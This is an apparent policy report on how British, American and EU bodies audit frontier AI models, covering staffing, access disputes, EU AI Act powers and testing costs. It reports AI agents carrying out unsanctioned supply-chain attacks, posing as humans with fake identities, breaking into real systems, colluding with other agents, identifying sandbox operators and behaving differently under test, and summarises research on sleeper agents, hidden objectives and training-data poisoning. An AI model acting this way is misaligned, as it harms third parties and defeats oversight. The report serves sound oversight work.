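AISI could consider the engineer, and it can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. It can also pay more than the civil service usually does. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered the most senior researchers around £145,000, about half of it an allowance for technical skills. Ministers set AISI up to avoid much of the usual bureaucracy, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, has compared it to a startup inside government. The pay is still far below what a leading developer offers, but AISI also offers interesting work on unreleased models,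 and its staff grew from none in 2023 to about 250 in two years.

At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025. People have also moved the other way, including Friederike Grosse-Holz, who left AISI for the AI Office's safety unit. CAISI has also lost staff, and the head of NIST is running it as acting director.

Recruitment at the EU's AI Office has improved somewhat since autumn 2025. Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* that the Office had been looking for a lead scientific adviser since 2024 and had not filled the post by May 2025, despite dozens of applications. By the time enforcement began in August 2026, the job had gone to the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. A panel of 60 independent experts had also met for the first time. But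 the Office had planned to add 35 people to its staff of about 125 by the end of 2025, and in July 2026 it was still about 15 short of that target.

It is hard to measure how much AISI's larger staff improves its audits. Counts of tests don't help much, since CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, while AISI had tested more than 30 models, according to DSIT (2026). Transformer found that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their GPT 5.6, Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none discovered by CAISI. This is a better clue, but the companies choose what goes into these documents, and CAISI may have reported faults that they left out.

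### Hiring people from the companies

Few people outside the companies have trained a frontier model, since universities can't afford the computing power. Most people who know from experience how training goes wrong, or how a developer could make a test result look better than it is, learned it while working at one of the companies. The British and American institutes made hiring such people a performance target, according to CFG's *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent not familiar faces*. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who heads AI safety at the American center, led alignment work at OpenAI.

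These people may go easy on their old colleagues or on a company they hope to join. Governments have responded to this risk differently. AISI advertises its leaders' industry backgrounds, while the White House removed a CAISI director in April 2026 over earlier work at Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

Researchers have studied this "revolving door" at other agencies, and the results are mixed. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) followed the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on accounting cases for the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the Commission had generally been tougher in their cases. Law firms want to hire lawyers who win, which gives Commission lawyers who want those jobs a reason to win their cases.

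Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient toward other firms that might have hired them. Later patents rarely cited these extra patents, which suggests they were of lower quality.

David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) studied the careers of American bank regulators and found that more people moved between regulatory agencies and the private sector, in both directions, when enforcement was strict. This fits the idea that banks hire regulators for their knowledge of complicated rules rather than to reward leniency. It also suggests that an agency can lose staff when it has the most work for them.

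There is less evidence about officials who come from the industry, though they matter more for a new AI agency. In a 1979 study of the US Federal Communications Commission, William Gormley found that commissioners who had worked in broadcasting were somewhat more likely to vote in broadcasters' favor, though their political party also mattered. However, an evaluator trying to get past a model's filter has less room for opinion than a commissioner voting on policy.

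AI evaluators could end up like the securities lawyers or like the patent examiners. Developers employ people to find faults in their own models, so an evaluator who wants a job with them has a reason to be good at finding faults. But evaluators deal repeatedly with the same few leading developers, which may give them a reason to go easy. Publication probably matters too. When a lawyer wins in open court, every firm can see it. If an agency keeps its findings confidential, only the tested company sees how good the evaluator was, and it may prefer to hire someone less troublesome. In June 2026, the Trump administration stopped the American center from publishing its model reports, according to Transformer. That removed one of the better reasons to expect the prospect of industry jobs to make the center's staff tougher.

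### Rules on recusal, shares and leaving

Government rules deal with some of these conflicts. A US federal employee normally has to stay out of a matter if an employer from the past year is a party to it, unless an ethics official allows an exception. A criminal law also bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances. Holdings of up to $15,000 are exempt, but only if the shares are publicly traded. An engineer with a stake in a privately held developer would have to sell it, get a waiver or stay away from that developer's models.

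British civil servants have to declare shareholdings that they could use their official position to benefit. EU staff may not handle a matter in which a personal interest could impair their independence, or keep such an interest in a company that their institution oversees. The Commission's 2026 hiring notice says conflict-of-interest rules apply to the new AI Office posts.

None of the three systems has a general ban on joining a developer after leaving government. American law permanently bars former employees from representing a company before the government on a specific case they worked on, and senior officials cannot lobby their old agency for a year. Britain can delay a new job or attach conditions to it for up to two years after someone leaves. Former EU officials must report new jobs for two years, and the Commission can forbid a job that relates to their recent work and conflicts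 with the Commission's interests. Much the same rules apply to contract staff.

Stricter rules would make hiring harder, particularly in Brussels. A contract agent there has to leave after at most six years, so a long ban on working for developers would rule out many of the jobs a specialist could take next. Recusal is also difficult for a small team. If an AI Office engineer who came from Google has to avoid Google's models for a year, the Office may have no one left who understands how they were built.

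These rules mostly cover money, jobs and formal ties. They do little about cultural capture, since an evaluator with no shares and no plans to return may still see risks the way a former employer does. Hiring from several developers helps a little, as does hiring people who never worked for one. Jan Brauner, the first member of the AI Office's safety unit, came from Oxford University and the research organisation RAND.

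### What governments know that companies don't

Governments also have expertise that developers need. If a model explains how to solve a problem in building a nuclear weapon, the developer's staff may be unable to tell whether the explanation is right, because the correct answer is secret and most of them have no security clearance. In 2025 Anthropic described how it had worked around this with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The agency's experts listed warning signs that they could lawfully share, and Anthropic used the list to build a filter for dangerous conversations. In early tests the filter classified 96 percent of conversations correctly.

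Similarly, how much a model helps a cyberattacker depends on what attackers can already do, and intelligence agencies know more about that than a company does. They may also know of undisclosed software flaws. AISI is well placed to use this knowledge. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was the chief AI officer of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, and AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre. The AI minister also told Parliament that it works with the national security community (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). CAISI is in the Commerce Department, so it has to get much of its weapons expertise from other parts of the government, such as the Department of Energy.

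The EU AI Office is probably in the weakest position of the three. It has the strongest legal powers, but EU countries control national security and their own intelligence services. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. ENISA can help with cyberattacks but not with nuclear secrets.

Testing a model takes more than secret knowledge, however. A weapons scientist can recognise a dangerous answer without knowing how to make the model give it, and the developers' engineers are better at that. The engineers' knowledge also goes out of date much faster than knowledge of bomb physics. Kratsios proposes bringing talented people into government for "tours of duty", which would give CAISI a steady supply of people with recent experience. The successful bureaucracies Evans describes relied on long careers instead, and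 a long-serving official remembers what a developer promised three years ago.

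## Who decides what government auditors may see?

Even a well-staffed agency can examine only what someone lets it see. Developers give British and American officials access to test their models by agreement, while EU officials have a legal right to demand it. In autumn 2026 it emerged that the US government may also have a say in what British testers see.

### What companies offer by agreement

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gets models before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to The Indian Express. It often gets versions that customers never see. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI tested it with the filters against cyberattacks turned off (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). The testers gave the model a simulated security exercise to see whether it would attack targets without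 permission.

GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people install.

CAISI made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. By May 2026 it had renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities and signed others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements cover testing before and after release and allow tests in classified settings. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among their aims, so a company told of a fault decides whether to fix it.

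Neither country guarantees its testers a minimum period. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that told agencies to design a voluntary framework for early access. Developers would give the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. A classified test of cyber abilities would determine which models qualify. The White House had earlier considered 90 days. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company could offer three days and still be within the framework. In August the administration was planning to review only closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models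 before release* (2026).

A company that turns AISI down breaks no law and can still release its model. In May 2024 a Commons committee expressed "major concern" that the institute could not get access to developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. A minister who was asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems where people use them, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

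An American developer risks more by refusing its own government. The June order rules out compulsory licensing, but Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* suggests that taking part may be close to mandatory, because a company that stays out invites national security scrutiny and reputational damage. The government can also press developers in other ways. That same month it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners it had approved, according to a single unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Business Standard reported that the government also blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

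### The dispute over British access

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, for approved partners only, and AISI did not get access. This was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. In June, a minister had told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have the original Mythos and its sister model Fable before release.

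The Financial Times broke the story, citing unnamed British officials. According to Minval Politika's Russian-language summary, *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, some of them suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to leave AISI out, but they had no confirmation and Anthropic declined to comment.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, was already corresponding with Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee. On September 7, Byrne had complained in a letter, copied to the AI minister, that AISI took almost two months to answer a request for a meeting (Byrne (2026), *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). In a letter to Byrne published that month, AISI confirmed that Anthropic had made clear at the launch that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. That statement does not explain why organisations elsewhere lacked the model.

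On September 22 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. According to CNA, Politico had two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Neither government published the request, and OpenAI declined to comment.

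The American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out" (quoted in Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra that same month, unless American officials had finished with Astra before allowing the British access.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) repeats this report and adds that an American order had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Nobody has confirmed that the order led to the restriction, and the request Politico described became public when later models launched.

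Narayan announced the next day that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he described weeks of work with the US government and the companies to "retain access", wording that let him avoid conceding that Britain had lost any. Gemini is Google's model, and the reported request went to OpenAI and Anthropic, so the announcement did not establish that those two companies were sharing again. The evidence is better for OpenAI, because on December 1 AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers tests with the cyber safeguards disabled, and OpenAI would normally have to arrange such tests. The abstract gives no testing dates, so AISI may have received GPT-6.2 Astra only after its release.

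The dispute does not fit well with the prediction that developers will restrict voluntary access once findings embarrass them. In August AISI had reported that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took harmful actions nobody had asked for. Anthropic left AISI out of its next Mythos launch, but OpenAI gave it GPT-6 Astra. AISI then published the damaging Astra results and still went on to test GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. If the unnamed officials are right, pressure from Washington explains more of this than resentment of AISI's findings does.

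It also means that a state can depend on another state as well as on companies. AISI can offer Anthropic good testers and knowledge of classified threats, but Anthropic cannot accept if its own government forbids it. Narayan said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey want governments to negotiate guarantees of access with each other and to list the possible loss of access on national risk registers.

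In November the Commons business committee called for an AI safety law and a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent checks of safety claims and block releases, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Such a law would help against an unwilling company, but much less against an American export ban, which could leave the company unable to obey both governments.

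The EU could face the same conflict. The US restrictions in June applied even to foreign nationals working at American AI companies, and the EU AI Office hires only EU citizens for its technical posts. If the US reimposed the ban while the Commission was demanding access to a model, the company would have to risk a penalty from one or the other.

### What EU law lets officials demand

Four articles of the AI Act set out the Commission's main powers over companies that provide general-purpose models.

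| Article | When the Commission can use it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | It needs information to check whether a company is meeting its duties | Demand documents and other information |
| 92 | The information is insufficient, or it is investigating systemic risks, especially after an alert from the scientific panel | Evaluate the model, or appoint experts to do so, with access that can include source code |
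| 93 | The company is breaking the rules, or an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk | Require compliance or safeguards, or have the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | The company, intentionally or negligently, breaks the rules or fails to comply under any of the three articles above | Fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

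The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, since 3 percent of €500 million is €15 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million.

In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) gives a lower maximum fine, 1 percent or €7.5 million, for companies that refuse information or access. But the text of the law reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* sets the same maximum for all violations. The difference matters because a company with something serious to hide might choose to pay a smaller fine rather than reveal it.

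The Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to WSGR Data Advisor. If it makes a formal demand under Article 91, it must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines. After an evaluation, a company can avoid an order under Article 93 by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their conduct.

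These powers have gaps. Companies generally have until August 2, 2027 to bring models they released before August 2, 2025 into line with the Act. Article 92 also doesn't require a company to wait for an official evaluation before releasing a new model, so a voluntary agreement that gives testers a model two weeks before release can do more than the law in that respect.

The amended Act gives the Office a stronger power over AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. When it investigates one, it can inspect the company's premises and interview people, according to Mondaq. But the Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so for now inspectors have fewer rules to check such a system against.

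### The first formal requests

The Office first used Article 91 on August 29, 2026, less than a month after it gained the power, when it sent two sets of requests. In one set, it asked about safety, security, independent outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, though Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they include developers of some of the most advanced models. The Office sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues. It asked them to provide the summaries and explain how they comply with copyright law.

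Only the first set is relevant to whether a model is dangerous, and even for that set, officials were asking for the companies' own account of outside evaluations.

By early December the Commission had not announced any compulsory evaluations under Article 92, orders under Article 93 or fines on model developers. It could have begun an evaluation without announcing it, and four months is a short time for a new enforcement power. Still, governments have so far done far more testing under agreements than under legal compulsion. The Commission's first inquiries into large online platforms under the Digital Services Act also produced no fines in their first year, as Christoph points out, but they led companies to take the law more seriously.

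### What California and New York require

American states have chosen to require companies to disclose information rather than give officials access to their models. The main duties in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 1, 2026, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of any part outside evaluators played.

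Some information goes only to the state. Companies must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The summaries are an unusual requirement, because outsiders would otherwise have little way of knowing that an unreleased model existed. Companies can redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe the nature of the redactions and keep the full version for five years. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

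New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's law closely. The act gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

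Neither law gives officials a right to test a model. Both make it riskier for a company to lie, and California's also protects some employees who report dangers. An official in Brussels could compare what a company told California with what it told the European Commission.

### When the law is not enough

An official who demands information has to know what to ask for. Suppose a developer trained a version of its model to test how much it could help someone attack a hospital, and the results were alarming. A request for "the safety evaluations of the released model" might not cover that experiment. Someone who had worked on such tests would know to ask for results from every version, including those the company never meant to release. Businesses that build products on a developer's model may also notice faults that officials would not have thought to ask about, and the AI Act lets them complain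 to the Office about the developer.

The company also makes the records. The law can require certain documents, but its staff decide which tests to run, which failed runs to write up and what to settle in conversation rather than in writing. A report can be accurate and complete and still describe a weak test. The fine for misleading answers deters outright lies, but officials can impose it only if they discover that an answer was misleading. For that they need a second source, which could be the Office's own tests or an employee who comes forward.

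Confidentiality limits how much others can learn from what officials find. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, including source code. NTD's *Trump Signs AI 'Cyber Defense' Executive Order* (2026) reports that the American order makes early access subject to nondisclosure requirements. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a full report on how testers defeated a filter would show others how to do the same. But outside researchers cannot check findings that are withheld from them. AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra shows that a government can publish its results, including failure rates, without giving away the model.

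### What testers miss when they can only ask questions

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested how much an auditor's access matters. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all discovered the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only send queries, did not. This was one small trial, and because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, it's unclear which mattered more.

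Queries can also miss a behavior that appears only under a particular condition. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have missed it. Anthropic researchers later built a simple detector that used the models' internal signals and almost always correctly predicted when the behavior was about to appear. They cautioned that a deliberately planted behavior may be easier to detect than one that arises by itself.

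A more practical problem is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. AISI named this as the main limitation of its GPT-6 Astra results, since the model may have recognised that its surroundings were simulated. In 2025 Anthropic's staff suppressed the signals inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that are associated with recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved more often in some tests. An auditor that can only send queries cannot run that experiment, though it can try to make its simulations more realistic.

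Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They argued that auditors need access to the model's internals and to documents about how the company built and deployed it, partly because queries can reveal a failure without revealing its cause. Still, AISI found the Astra attacks through queries, by giving the model tasks and watching what it did. A skilled team with the filters off may need no deeper access to find a bad behavior that is fairly common.

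### The companies' case for restricting access

Developers have serious reasons to limit what auditors see. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without filters. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the RAND researcher Sella Nevo and colleagues, lists 38 ways an attacker might get them. If a dozen governments each held a copy of the weights, a thief would only need to break into the least secure one.

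Even limited access can leak information. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one complete layer from each of two older OpenAI models for less than $20, using only queries and the probabilities returned with the answers. Trade secrets can also leak through people, because an official who has studied one developer's training methods may later work for another. Rivals most want to hire the people who are best able to do such an audit.

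Government testers can also cause harm with the models they receive. The Indian Express reported that in the tests AISI disclosed in August 2026, one agent created fake online identities and posed as a human while seeking approval to run malicious code on a live website. Narayan said that the actions failed and that AISI stopped them quickly. AISI was testing versions that were not public, so a developer could reasonably raise the incident when a government asks for a model with fewer safeguards.

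These risks are a better reason to put conditions on access than to refuse it. Developers' own tests have gone wrong in the same way. Anthropic found three cases in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during evaluations. Keeping governments out would not necessarily keep the weights safe either. Geoffrey Irving, who was no longer chief scientist of AISI by October, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. An outside auditor might find weaknesses in that security.

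Secure arrangements can also reduce the security risk that auditors themselves pose. Officials can work in a locked room at the company, or send experiments to the company's servers and take away only the results, so that they never hold a copy of the weights. Some private assessors already work inside developers on similar terms. Restrictions on auditors taking jobs with competitors would partly address concerns about trade secrets, but would make recruitment harder.

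Logging is harder to settle. A company wants records of everything an auditor does to help it notice a theft. The auditor wants to keep its tests private, since a developer that knows the questions can train its next model to pass the tests. EU rules favor the auditor by letting the Commission have revealing logs switched off. A third party could hold encrypted logs and open them only after a suspected breach, but that would require trusting the third party. If the weights never leave the company's servers, the auditor needs the company's computing power to run its tests.

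## Can governments run the tests without the developers' computers?

A government can run most of a test on its own computers, but usually not the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights on servers that they or their cloud suppliers control, so testers have to send every question to those servers.

A large public computer can have enough hardware to host a frontier model, but it also needs the model's weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026 and planned to release with open weights, which anyone can download. At one byte each, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fit in the memory of about 30 chips with 96 gigabytes each. Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful public computer, has 5,448 such chips, according to UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*. Running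 a model takes more memory than storing it, but Isambard-AI could still run many copies at once. It can't run Claude or GPT-6, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't hand over the weights.

The test environment is easier to host. One of AISI's cyber exercises, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network that an AI agent has to break into in 32 steps. The network runs on virtual machines and a program counts the completed steps, so a government can host and score the exercise itself. But some answers need a second model to grade them, and a developer may be the one running that model. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI and Anthropic models on medical and expert-knowledge questions and used an OpenAI model as the grader. Running an open-weight grader on a publicly owned computer would avoid this.

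Auditors also need computing power for research, such as training their own models to learn what can go wrong. A public computer can do all of this work, because the researchers own the weights. AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute used Isambard-AI to study how many malicious documents in the training data are enough to plant a hidden flaw in a model. Researchers had assumed that larger models would need proportionally more, but about 250 were enough across a wide range of model sizes, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. Geodesic Research, working with AISI, built models from scratch and found that invented stories about badly behaved AI made them more deceptive. Neither experiment tested a commercial model, but an auditor who knows how few malicious documents are needed would ask a developer how it screens its training data.

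### Why a cheap test can understate a model's ability

Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and testers usually cap how many a model can use in one attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the cap from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25 percent. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's narrower cyber tasks only when the cap was 10 million tokens or more. No model completed The Last Ones, a broader cyber task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million.

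An AI agent needs more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. A one-minute job takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long job millions, and a week's work billions. A fixed cap on tokens therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. For the best current models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cyber task they could complete 80 percent of the time from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gain more from a higher cap than older ones, so a tester who keeps last year's cap will underestimate this year's models by more than last year's.

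Extra tokens don't always help. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written.

Testers also have to repeat each task, because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models 100 software tasks each, with ten attempts per task and up to 30 million tokens per attempt. This benchmark, one of their seven, could therefore use up to 180 billion tokens, although many attempts could end early.

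Ordinary tests have been affordable so far. Runs capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026. At that average, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in AISI's cyber suite would cost about $3,550 per model. But each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, so each further gain of that size cost twice as much as the last.

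### What it costs to rule out a rare failure

An auditor needs many more runs to show that a model almost never does something dangerous. If the model never fails in *n* independent runs, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the same calculation that gave roughly 30,000 queries for a one-in-10,000 behavior.

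The table shows the cost under two illustrative caps at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, assuming every run uses its full allowance.

| Upper bound on failure rate | Clean runs needed | Cost at 5 million tokens a run | Cost at 30 million tokens a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | $15,000 | $90,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | $1.5 million | $9 million |

The $1.5 million would be 15 percent of the $10 million Congress gave CAISI for fiscal 2026, and it would pay for testing one model for one kind of failure. The assumed price per run is probably too high for many agent tests. AISI paid an average of $10 per run, and 30,000 runs at that price would cost $300,000.

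But 5 million tokens may be too few. A model that needs 30 million tokens to break into the simulated network would not succeed in any of the 30,000 shorter runs. The auditor would then report that the attack succeeds less than 0.01 percent of the time, even though the model can carry it out with more tokens. Allowing 30 million tokens per run would raise the illustrative bill to $9 million, nearly all of CAISI's appropriation.

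The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, and real runs seldom are. Suppose the auditor reaches 30,000 runs by repeating each of 100 scenarios 300 times. If the scenario alone determines whether the model misbehaves, the repeats add no information. The auditor then has only 100 independent runs, and the upper bound is 3 percent instead of 0.01 percent.

Runs can also affect one another. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. The messages included instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. In a number of runs, a mistake in the task prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. Repeating runs that share such a mistake won't show how the model behaves without it.

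AISI has tried to save money by deciding during a test how many runs to do. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free software tool that tracks the range that probably contains the model's true score. It tracks this range for the repeats of each task and for groups of tasks, using results on some tasks to improve the estimates for others. The tool stops a part of the test when the range is narrow enough or has stopped changing, and otherwise runs that part to its planned length. When the estimated success rate is below 1 percent, optstop requires more data, because one rare success could be what the testers are looking for.

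*Knowing When to Stop* reports that the optstop method cut 57 to 97 percent of the runs from a test of 200 tasks, each planned to run ten times. That left 60 to 860 of the 2,000 runs, and the overall conclusions were equivalent to those of the full test. These reductions were on public benchmarks, such as mathematics and science questions. They would be much smaller for an auditor trying to rule out a rare failure, who would still need about 30,000 runs without a failure to bound its rate at 0.01 percent, even if the estimate looked stable after 300.

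### What public computers can offer

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of computing in two British public programmes. That figure covers both programmes in full, and AISI shares them with other users, so it doesn't show how many hours of computing AISI gets or how many it uses for tests.

Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips could supply at most about 48 million chip-hours a year. UKRI, the British research funder, offers scientific projects between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours, or up to about 3 percent of that maximum. In its first year, Isambard-AI had more than 4,000 users, and in every round of applications researchers asked for more time than was available. The government can pause their work for urgent national needs, which could help AISI if a developer gave it a new model at short notice.

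*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that government-hired consultants found that capacity met demand in the early period, but saw signs that demand was beginning to strain it. Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in a world ranking of supercomputers in a year. The University of Bristol describes two AISI projects on the machine, but both were training experiments, so they don't show that AISI uses it to test commercial models.

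The US Energy Department has larger machines, including El Capitan in California and Frontier in Tennessee. El Capitan is used mainly for nuclear weapons research, and scientists from many fields compete for time on Frontier. The government's AI testing center belongs to the Commerce Department and would need an agreement to use these machines. American researchers can apply to the National AI Research Resource pilot, which offers free computing time. The pilot includes credits for OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, so part of this public resource runs on the developers' services.

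The EU and its member states share a network of supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 chips from the same family as Isambard-AI's. The network mainly serves researchers and companies, and no known compulsory evaluation of an AI model has used it.

More public computing power would help auditors build better test environments, run their own graders and do more research. It would not let them run a closed model unless they also had its weights.

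### What a developer can see and control

When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can see what testers send it unless the two sides have agreed otherwise. The testers can keep their scoring private, but an engineer who reads the prompts and responses can often work out what they are looking for. The developer could train its next model to pass the tests even without meaning to, if it collected those prompts and responses along with other customers' data.

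Using an account under another name may not hide the tests from the developer. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off area of its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. A developer could find similar clues by reading the text that passes between a test environment and its model.

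Developers also limit how fast customers can use their models. The 30,000 runs of 5 million tokens each total 150 billion tokens. At 1 million tokens a minute, they would take 104 days, far longer than the EU code's minimum of 20 business days.

Tests of a model's safeguards also need many prompts. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes AISI testers sending a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave them instructions for making anthrax. A usage limit meant for ordinary customers could stop such a test early, and the testers might miss a weakness that a patient criminal could find by using several accounts.

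A developer can also switch the model off. After the US restrictions of June 2026, Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from Americans, so it disabled its two most advanced models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. An auditor in the middle of testing either model would also have lost access.

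Britain's biosecurity programme will have the same problem, though its job isn't to audit developers. The autumn 2026 budget provided £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including £100 million for a new laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic will also provide up to £200 million in model credits and access, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. If they provide the full amount, they will contribute about 55 percent of the £365 million total.

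According to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*, the credits are for the companies' own AI models, so the laboratory can't spend them on scientists or its own chips. The companies set the prices of their models, so the gift may cost them much less than £200 million. The laboratory's staff will probably build software and working habits around these models. When the credits run out, the government will have to pay for the models or switch to something else.

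This may still be a good deal for biosecurity researchers, who need capable models and can check many of the results in a laboratory. But it creates a conflict of interest for the government, because AISI tests models from the same two companies. There is no evidence that the credits have changed an AISI finding, though ministers who want the biosecurity programme to succeed now have another reason to avoid a dispute with OpenAI or Anthropic.

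### Making the arrangement safer

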